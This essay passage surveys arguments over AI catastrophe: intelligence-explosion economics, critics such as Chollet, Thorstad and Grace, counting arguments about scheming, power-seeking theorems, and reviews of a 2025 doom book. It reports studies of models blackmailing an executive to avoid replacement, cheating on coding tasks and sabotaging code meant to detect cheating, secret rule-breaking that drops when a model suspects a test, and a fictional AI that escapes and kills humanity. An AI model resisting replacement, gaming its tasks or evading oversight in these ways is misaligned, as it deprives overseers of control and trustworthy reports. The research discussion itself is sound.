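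The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions. Counting experiments captures the objection better, but the data for it are much worse. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of full-size experiments a company could run had never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

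Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, work through the case in between, where σ is 1. If computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output, AI labour accounts for the remaining third, which cuts the returns to about a third of their value and puts them below 1. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams and measuring how much progress each team makes. This would probably settle the matter better than any analysis of past spending.

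Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They could also experiment on small models and extrapolate to larger ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

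Extrapolating from past progress is less reliable if the best ideas help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much past progress came from such ideas. A company with a fixed stock of chips could then use up the improvements available at that scale, however many AI researchers it ran. Eth and Davidson raise the same possibility, which counts against using any historical value of r for a period when hardware is fixed.

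Training a new model also takes time, often months. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. After a 30-fold gain, for example, it could train a model with ten times the effective computing power in a third of the time. Toby Ord gives the delay more weight in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The usual formula treats improvement as continuous, but a new AI system has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord proves that capability can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time for each cycle shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every cycle takes at least a week, for instance, that can't happen no matter how much each cycle adds.

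Ord is an insider who thinks this kind of self-improvement might be extremely dangerous, and his proof still allows that progress could accelerate enormously before the cycles stopped getting shorter. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, forecast something more modest than the infinite curve. They guess there is about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

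The model also assumes that AI can replace every human researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops this assumption and separates gains in efficiency, which let a company run more AI researchers, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If research requires every task to be done, adding copies of an AI that can't do some of them will help less and less. The model leaves out shortages of computing power, so even a favourable result wouldn't answer Whitfill and Wu.

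A thousand copies of one AI may also not be worth a thousand researchers. In an online discussion of the paper *Rebooting the singularity*, Davidson's co-author argued that copies of one talented researcher could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring eventually has to accept weaker candidates. One reader replied that a company staffed only by such copies would be a "literal groupthink factory". Both points are reasonable, but the reader's objection matters more as the number of copies grows, and an intelligence explosion would need a great many. The same reader found that the draft had misquoted Epoch AI's estimates of r, in one case by a factor of ten, and the co-author agreed to correct them.

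### Chollet on intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. He argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive, and a clever child raised in the jungle never learns to read. He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up a conveyor belt doesn't speed up the rest of a factory. He also argued that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world, and that civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for centuries without an intelligence explosion. In an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he argued that science advances at a steady pace even though the number of scientists grows exponentially.

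Chollet later complained on Twitter that he had received only "braindead arguments and insults" in response. Yudkowsky thought Chollet deserved better and answered him almost paragraph by paragraph in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Several of the replies succeed. Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this a trivial fact about random problems that tells us nothing useful about the limits of AI. The real world has patterns, and Yudkowsky pointed out that people can exploit enough of them to walk on the Moon, while octopuses can't. He also argued that the gap between ordinary people and geniuses tells us little about what is possible, since all human brains share nearly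 the same design. By the same reasoning, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket would show that humans can't build one either.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. He asked why AI research should be different. One answer is that a computer can simulate Go perfectly, so each practice game takes very little computation, whereas an AI researcher has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. This is a narrower, stronger version of Chollet's point about the environment. Chollet also objected that other parts of a self-improving system would inevitably become bottlenecks, and Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this eight years later.

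Yudkowsky allowed for bottlenecks. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same speed, and guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold. He and Chollet therefore disagreed mainly about how much bottlenecks would slow progress, and neither had data. Yudkowsky also broadly accepted that recent science had advanced at a steady rate despite growing resources, and blamed human bureaucracy. Blaming bureaucracy is his weakest reply, because Bloom's evidence suggests that the problems themselves get harder.

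### Thorstad on growth

Thorstad (2024) makes a more careful critique in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI might come close to human levels of it. He disputes only the claim that self-improving systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Bostrom illustrated that claim with a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad points to a famous 1960 model of the world's population that fitted its data well but also predicted an infinite population by 2026.

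He gives five reasons for doubt:

1. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A single bottleneck, such as one slow step in an algorithm, can hold back the whole process.
4. Growth eventually meets physical limits, such as energy, money and the size of atoms.
5. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and similar tasks.

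Thorstad then argues that the main philosophical defences of the hypothesis don't overcome these doubts. The philosopher David Chalmers had claimed that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, citing the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when many easy advances had yet to be made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing computers, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably cleverer than Turing and designed nothing comparable. Bostrom had argued that people would put a lot of effort into improving AI and that this effort would readily produce improvements. Thorstad finds many of Bostrom's examples plausible, such as training AI on larger libraries, but says they show only that improvement is possible, not that it would continue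 through many rounds.

Thorstad's weakest reason is that gains have been linear. Ord points out in the Forethought paper that researchers usually measure chess skill in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A steady rise in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent, so whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. The same is true of Chollet's claim about science. Thorstad's argument about ideas is also incomplete, because his main example is the chip industry, where r was well above 1. He is right that even slightly diminishing productivity would slow progress greatly when compounded over many cycles, but the number of AI researchers also compounds, and the formula compares the two effects.

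The bottleneck argument and the demand for evidence that growth would be sustained both hold up much better. Eth and Davidson concede that r must eventually fall, since a fixed set of chips can do only so much. They see no reason to expect the limit to be just above human level, but that doesn't show how far above it the limit is.

*Rebooting the singularity* responds to recent philosophical critics by distinguishing a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. Davidson and his colleague argue that the weak version would be nearly as worrying for safety and is much easier to defend. This reply is partly convincing, because Carlsmith's argument needs only systems that can outplan people and gain power, which may not take a thousandfold lead. But Thorstad's objection is still a strong one, because it has pushed defenders towards a more modest claim.

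Thorstad is therefore an exception to the complaint that critics don't engage. He targets a premise the classic argument needs, answers its leading defenders in detail, and raises doubts that insiders haven't resolved with their own models. It is less clear that he counts as an outsider, because he published an earlier version of his paper in 2022 while he was at the Global Priorities Institute. That version called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published one calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend. Chollet was plainly an outsider. He chose an important premise and stated the best objection to it, but he mixed that objection with weaker ones and never estimated how much a bottleneck would matter.

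### A small survey of forecasters

In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. That would mean as much progress in some two-year period as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress as growth in "effective compute", which combines larger computers with better algorithms. The median expert gave this tripling a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent.

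The participants also answered assuming that AI would soon outdo human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' hardly moved, reaching 20.5 percent. Much of the disagreement about speed thus depended on whether AI would soon outdo researchers at such projects, which people can test. Both groups would have learned little from AI beating researchers at day-long tasks, since many already expected that by 2027.

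The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The median expert gave each event more than an 18 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5 percent. The gap remained when they assumed that the pace of progress had increased threefold or tenfold. The superforecasters pointed to physical obstacles and expected people to intervene.

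The survey had 18 participants, so the medians could easily shift if one or two people changed their minds. METR says the experts don't represent AI specialists in general and that some may have understood the questions differently. Still, the survey suggests that knowing the value of r would not settle how worried people should be.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial part of AI research. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, and researchers who used its Mythos Preview model estimated that it made them about four times as productive. When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by AI, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the previous year's models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing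 devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures the speed of research. Engineers can merge more code without learning more, and people judge their own productivity badly. An influential 2025 experiment found that AI had made experienced programmers slower. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, therefore calculated how much AI help a self-sustaining acceleration would require, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the score. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double the research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

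The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's models rose by 16 points after February 2025, when coding agents were new and had no clear benefit. Even if the fourfold estimate is right, the gain is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they believe the gain per point has been rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. They also warn that AI might accelerate only in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and software, and improve more slowly elsewhere.

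Google DeepMind gave two different accounts of its progress. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored unusually high, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater investment. But in late November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

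The two statements may be compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without additional help, and AI could be keeping it steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant the weeks since the October report, or used the term for any help from AI. Companies have reasons to exaggerate such help to investors and to play it down to regulators, so a measured trend deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. The October figures are hard to reconcile with an explosion already under way at Google. They are weaker evidence about other companies, and METR thinks AI probably caused much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

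Kaplan's December statement for Anthropic contains evidence for both sides. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to capability growth in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Eth and Davidson had estimated that the largest training runs were already close to that level in early 2025. Models therefore improved a great deal without much larger runs, which counts against the idea that software progress stops when training runs stop growing.

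But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can keep its final training runs small and still use enormous amounts of computing power on experiments to work out how to train its models. If experiments are the scarce input, a company with millions of AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to run them on. Outsiders can't tell how scarce experiments are, because companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, though Cunningham and colleagues have asked them to.

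## Whether AI systems will have dangerous goals and seek power

The classic argument also requires that AI's goals differ from ours (premise 3) and lead it to seek power (premise 4). The orthogonality thesis implies that bad goals are possible, but not that they are probable. To show that they are probable, believers have often argued that very few possible goals are compatible with human survival, so an AI whose goals nobody controls will almost certainly have deadly ones. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the move from possibility to probability a "switcheroo" that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

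In his 2020 interview, Garfinkel objected that counting possible designs predicts little about what gets built when somebody is selecting among them. Most ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With 100 windows, there are about 10^30 combinations of open and closed, and only one has them all closed. We still expect the windows to be closed in flight, because engineers don't choose designs at random.

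Garfinkel also questioned the idea that developers will first build a very intelligent machine and then give it a goal. In modern machine learning, the same training often produces both the intelligence and the goal. If a household robot tidied up by throwing everything away, its makers would say it didn't work yet and would have to correct its goal before they could sell it. Developers may therefore often have to get better at giving systems the right goals before they can make them more capable.

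The best reply to both points is that training selects for behaviour, not motives, and an engineer can't see a hidden motive the way they can see an open window. This reply also applies to Kruel's argument about competing products.

### Counting schemers

In a 2023 report, Carlsmith built on that reply to make a new counting argument about "scheming", in which an AI pretends to have the intended goals so that it can gain power later. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because any such goal gives it a reason to behave well until training is over. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

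Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the counting argument to a case where the answer is known. They describe a neural network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. An astronomical number of functions get all 992 examples right, and nearly all of them get the other sums wrong. By this reasoning, the network should memorise its examples and fail on everything else, but it learned to add. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data, so such networks do exist, but ordinary training avoids them.

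The result of a count also depends on what one counts. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is one in three if you pick the line's two ends at random, one in two if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and one in four if you pick the line's midpoint at random. "A random goal" is just as ambiguous. The post still says that counting arguments provide some evidence, and that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that reliably produces AI that won't kill us.

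The most important reply to Belrose and Pope's essay came from a commenter, who argued that an AI able to scheme, unlike a network that adds badly, would have a reason to pass its training. It would give the right answers whatever its goal was, so its success would be no evidence of what that goal was. The commenter agreed that counting possible goals provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out such scheming. The disagreement therefore depends on whether training produces systems that understand their situation and plan around it, which counting can't settle.

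Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their objection to the counting argument doesn't justify so low a number, since refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence that scheming is rare. Among their other reasons, they think an AI's "goal" is only a convenient description of many learned habits, so there is no separate inner goal that could be secretly wrong. They also say that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. They treat this second point briefly, but it deserves more work because it concerns what training favours.

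Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher who led the best-known mathematical work on power-seeking, turned against much of his own field in 2024. He wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. He agreed that counting arguments provide almost no evidence that AI systems will scheme. He also thought the word "reward" had misled the field. In practice, reward is a number that controls how strongly training adjusts a network after each action. Bostrom assumed in his book that a system trained this way would try to maximise the number itself, and so judged the method unpromising. Companies later used the same method to make chatbots helpful.

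Turner's conclusion was narrower than his tone suggests. He rejected the idea that language models would start to scheme even if nobody trained them to pursue goals. He explicitly excluded systems that people deliberately train to act on their own, and he still worried about people giving them large projects. Companies now train and sell many such agents, so his reassurance covers less of the industry than it did in 2024.

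### Grace's list of gaps

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, wrote the fullest critique from inside the field. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists 16 gaps in the argument and describes what the world might look like if each gap mattered, which makes it possible to check several of them.

One gap in the argument is that "goal-directed" can mean different things. A perfect maximiser would have reason to control anything that affected its goal, but no physical system can do the calculations this would require. Grace imagines a range that starts with a thermostat, then a thermostat that also operates the windows, and far beyond that a system that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. An AI could run a company's social media or help to make Walmart profitable without looking for strange new methods. If strong maximisers are as dangerous as the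 argument claims, they will also cause smaller problems for their owners, who will then have reason to prefer less goal-directed systems.

The reply is that capable agents are commercially valuable. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that AI able to carry out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. For this reason, one safe world Grace described has become less plausible. In that world, demand was mostly for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. But her distinction still holds, because an agent that works on a task for hours may have no goals beyond that task. Grace adds that only long-term goals would justify taking over the world, just as somebody who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to invest in better chess lessons.

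Another group of gaps concerns how wrong an AI's values must be to cause a disaster. People's values differ, so a future run by an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than one run by other people. Yudkowsky had argued that value is "fragile". In his example, if a description of human values leaves out boredom, the ideal future under that description might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that you could equally call faces fragile, since a face without a nose looks terrible. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but an AI trained on many photographs rarely leaves it out. She thinks the fear made more sense when people expected to write values down by hand.

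This is a strong objection to the King Midas version of premise 3, but Grace acknowledges that it is weaker against scheming. An AI that only pretended to have the intended values could have almost any other values, and more examples of good behaviour would mainly teach it what to imitate.

Grace also doubts that superior intelligence brings decisive power. Like Chollet, she thinks people owe most of their abilities to their society. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years. By this reasoning, we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than any person to outdo a whole society. People will also have AI tools, and can refuse to give AI systems property,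 wages or votes.

Grace concedes that AI would probably be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating. Companies can also run many copies of a system, and her argument is weak against a large group of copies working together. It is mainly an objection to the idea that one machine could win quickly, and only the classic argument depends on that idea.

Grace's last objection is that the argument proves too much, because it applies equally well to corporations. They pursue goals that nobody fully shares, seek power and can do things no individual can, but few people expect them to end the world. Believers can answer that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders. Grace accepts that such differences might matter, but says the argument should then include them. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she can't see how anyone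 would come to think such a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon, writing from outside the AI risk community, argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, which they say requires general intelligence of the kind people have. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, which they say holds only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end, because a generally intelligent system could also think about whether its ends were good. They conclude that the argument is invalid if its premises use different senses, and that at least one premise is false if they use the same sense.

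The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which maintains that the argument is "very much alive and kicking". One reply to the objection is that a system might examine its goals and still keep them, since it would judge them by what it already cared about. Another is that instrumental intelligence may be all that escaping control requires, if it includes planning, hacking and persuasion. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do "very significant damage" if people design or use it badly, though they don't regard this as a danger of superintelligence. Their objection could be right about the wording of Bostrom's argument and still change few believers' estimates of the risk.

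### Whether rational agents would seek power

Philosophers have examined instrumental convergence more precisely. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) disputes Bostrom's inference that an agent would pursue something because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take a lot of time and he might fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and acquire resources first.

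To see what rationality alone implies, Gallow supposes that an AI's desires are random. In a one-off choice between any two acts, the AI is then equally likely to prefer either. But he finds that it will tend to prefer acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. He concludes that these results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best, though they may still be a reason to worry. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the second of the three biases, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

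Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything a second does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position would let the agent do at least slightly better whatever its goals were, the agent will choose it with probability 1.

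This seems to contradict Gallow on survival, but Tarsney assumes that a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same results as if it had died, so survival only adds options. He admits this is an idealisation, and that real choices nearly always close off some options while opening others.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will favour. With ten possible outcomes, for example, one position might let an agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise one outcome's probability to 25 percent, with the rest at about 8 percent each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other nine prefers the first position, because it is then certain to be satisfied. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25 percent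 chance instead of 11, so neither position is simply more powerful.

The problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. A rational agent can't do better than that, whatever it wants. Tarsney's results are therefore most predictive in the classic scenario, where one system is far ahead, and least predictive in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources. Premise 4 thus depends partly on premise 2. Tarsney also remarks that even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

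Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks whether agents would pursue power far enough to cause a catastrophe. He would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying every rival. These examples show that wanting power isn't enough for a catastrophe, but they rely on people and countries having other values that hold them back. Premise 3 is about whether AI will have such values.

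Thorstad then examines the theorems by Turner and his colleagues. In one of their examples, an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while each room contains several states. Across every possible reshuffling of the rewards among the states, staying on is best at least as often as shutting down. Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. By the same theorem, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. Either this makes AI easy to contain, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

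| Work | Support for the concern | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Staying on is best for at least as many arrangements of rewards as shutting down | Depends on how the model divides shutdown into states |
| Gallow | Random agents favour certainty, keeping their desires and having later choices | No general bias towards survival or resources |
| Tarsney | Random agents favour strictly greater power, and near-absolute power is attractive to most | Many real options can't be ranked by power |
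| Thorstad | Accepts that power is useful for many goals | Finds no good argument that agents would pursue it to the point of catastrophe |

The positive results all assume random or reshuffled goals, so they have the same weakness as counting arguments. Gallow grants the assumption only for the sake of argument and says it is fair to expect an AI trained for a task to want to do that task. Tarsney likewise doesn't claim that real systems' goals will be random. The theorems describe what an agent would do if training left its goals to chance. Only evidence about trained systems can show how far training actually leaves goals to chance.

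### Goals in trained models

Early examples of wrong goals came from simple systems. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake. Another was supposed to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and learned to go right instead. Both examples support the believers' claim that a system can succeed in training while learning the wrong goal. But a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training rounds corrected the second agent. If most wrong goals were equally likely, such a small change should not have been enough.

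Thorstad doubts that such failures tell us much about language models. He borrowed a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it answered that it would not, for sensible moral reasons. This counts against the fear that AI will take instructions absurdly literally, but it is poor evidence about motives, because an AI that was hiding harmful goals would give the same answer.

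In June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional office where the AI learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried blackmail in 96 percent of runs. Bostrom's theory predicts that AI systems will resist replacement even when their assigned goal is harmless. The test also shows that a model can identify an act as wrong and still do it, which weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. But Anthropic had designed the situation to leave few other options, and it knew of no similar cases in real use.

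In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, researchers led by Jan Betley trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave no such answers. This result counts against Grace's hope that small errors in training produce only small errors in values. However, OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples largely undid this kind of damage, which supports the optimists.

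In November 2025, Anthropic reported a related result from training closer to its normal practice. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and in 12 percent of attempts it also tried to sabotage code meant to detect such behaviour. This supports the view that rewarding the wrong behaviour can produce worse motives than anyone intended. But telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely kept the cheating from leading to other misbehaviour, so developers had a simple remedy once they understood the cause.

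OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that special training had cut secret rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent of test cases to 0.4 percent. Critics of the counting argument would expect training to work about this well. Its defenders can point out that the trained model recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

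Critics have complained that the same result can thus fit both views. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The complaint is fair if believers count bad behaviour in tests as confirmation and good behaviour as a sign of deception. A better test is whether models act differently when they classify the situation as real. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that the scenario was a test.

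## One book reviewed by outsiders and insiders

Critics of the catastrophe argument usually answer different versions of it, written years apart, so their objections are hard to compare. But when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, newspaper critics and AI safety researchers reviewed the same text within weeks of each other.

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In an appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) repeats their thesis that if anybody builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. They reason that chess and Go programs didn't stop at human level, so AI will eventually surpass people at everything. They expect a superintelligence to have strange goals that nobody chose, with people in its way and no need for them as workers, trading partners or pets. Humanity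 will have only one chance to get those goals right, which they compare to launching a space probe that nobody can repair. The book's middle chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from a company called Galvanic and kills humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to this kind of research, international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips, and military strikes on countries that defy the ban.

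### Ten reviews

The outside reviews come from five general publications with different politics and readers. Ball (2025) wrote *The end is nigh* for the Spectator, a conservative British weekly. Grace Byron wrote a piece for the Washington Post, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal ran a shortened version as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* Reason, a libertarian magazine, published *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. The science writer Adam Becker reviewed the book for The Atlantic, and Sigal Samuel discussed it for Vox in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*.

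Among the insiders, Collier published *More Was Possible* in Asterisk, a magazine linked to effective altruism, and says she worries about superintelligence herself. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might have bad goals. Will MacAskill is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. Alexander gave his verdict on his blog and in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025). Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, are the hardest to classify. They have long debated AI risk, but they now run a company that aims to automate work, and they reject the community's main conclusion.

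This list of critics is hand-picked. All five insiders prompted further argument among people who work on AI risk, and each outside review makes a specific complaint. The list omits outsiders whom the book persuaded, such as Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times, who found its claims credible and could see no way to avoid the outcome. The premise numbers in the table refer to the classic argument.

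| Reviewer | Main objection | Premise attacked | Does the book or its online supplement answer it? | Known reply from the authors or MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Skips why safeguards must fail and why AI would have to kill people | 4 and 5 | Yes on killing, only partly on safeguards | None |
| Byron | Vague instructions, laboured arguments, too many parables | None | The supplement gives more detail on policy | None |
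| Reason | Builds the conclusion into the definition of intelligence | 5 | Partly, by describing one possible takeover | None |
| Becker | Makes no scientific case based on evidence | No single one | Partly, with examples of AI misbehaviour | None |
| Samuel, in Vox | Offers a worldview instead of an argument | No single one | No | None |
| Collier | Needs a sudden jump in capability but never defends it | 2, and through it 5 | Yes, by denying that it needs one | Yes, from Yudkowsky and a MIRI colleague |
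| Shlegeris | Ignores how much the world will change before superintelligence arrives | 5 | Hardly | None to the review itself |
| MacAskill | Doesn't justify near-certainty or a total halt | 3 and 5 | Partly | Yes, from a MIRI colleague |
| Alexander | The Sable story relies on a far-fetched leap | 2 | Yes, by saying the argument doesn't need that leap | Yes, from Yudkowsky |
| *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* | Offers no evidence and no theory that data could refute | Mainly 3 | Partly, with examples of AI misbehaviour | None |

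All five insiders attack an identifiable premise, but only two of the five outsiders do. That fits the complaint about outside critics, though the insiders' greater knowledge is only one possible reason. Collier's review is more than three times as long as Ball's, and Ball spends much of his space explaining who Yudkowsky is, which most of Collier's readers already knew. A newspaper critic also has to say whether a book is worth reading, so Byron's remarks about parables are part of the job. Ten selected reviews can't show how often either group finds the weak step in an argument, but they do show that outsiders can find it and that insiders sometimes miss it.

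### The missing step

Ball's best objection takes up less than a sentence. He says Yudkowsky and Soares explain current AI models well and then argue that a much more advanced AI could easily kill everyone, but never show "why safeguards would inevitably fail". He is right about the safeguards, but he also says they don't show why such an AI would necessarily kill people, which is unfair because they spend a chapter on it.

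Shlegeris, who works on safeguards, found the same gap and described it more exactly. He noticed that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between two claims. The first is that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with today's techniques, and he has a lot of sympathy with it. The second is the book's title, which has no such condition. To get from the first claim to the second, they could argue either that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like ours, perhaps because it is coming very soon, or that the world will have changed by then but the changes won't help. Shlegeris thinks they believe the latter but barely defend it. He expects that before superintelligence arrives, researchers will have worked with AI far more capable than today's and will have often seen it do harmful things that nobody intended.

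This objection is strong because it concerns a premise the title's claim depends on and could change an informed believer's estimate. Shlegeris remains worried. He would support the claim that nobody knows whether humanity will survive, that developers should have to show an extremely low risk of extinction, and that they aren't on track to do so. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* similarly accepts that a superintelligence could kill everyone but objects that the book leaves later assumptions unstated and undefended.

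One reader who defended the book online replied that safeguards built by clever people have already failed many times, so it is reasonable to expect more failures. Collier answered that companies had fixed most of the failures once they tried, and that the rest seemed to her more like haste or laziness than a problem too hard to solve. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI's o3 and two of Anthropic's Claude models often cheated on their tasks, and that the companies knew this before release but couldn't fix it in time. That shows a real but modest technical difficulty, and the participant thought cheating had since become less common. None of the examples from either side comes close to justifying the word "inevitably".

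### Whether a superintelligence wins by definition

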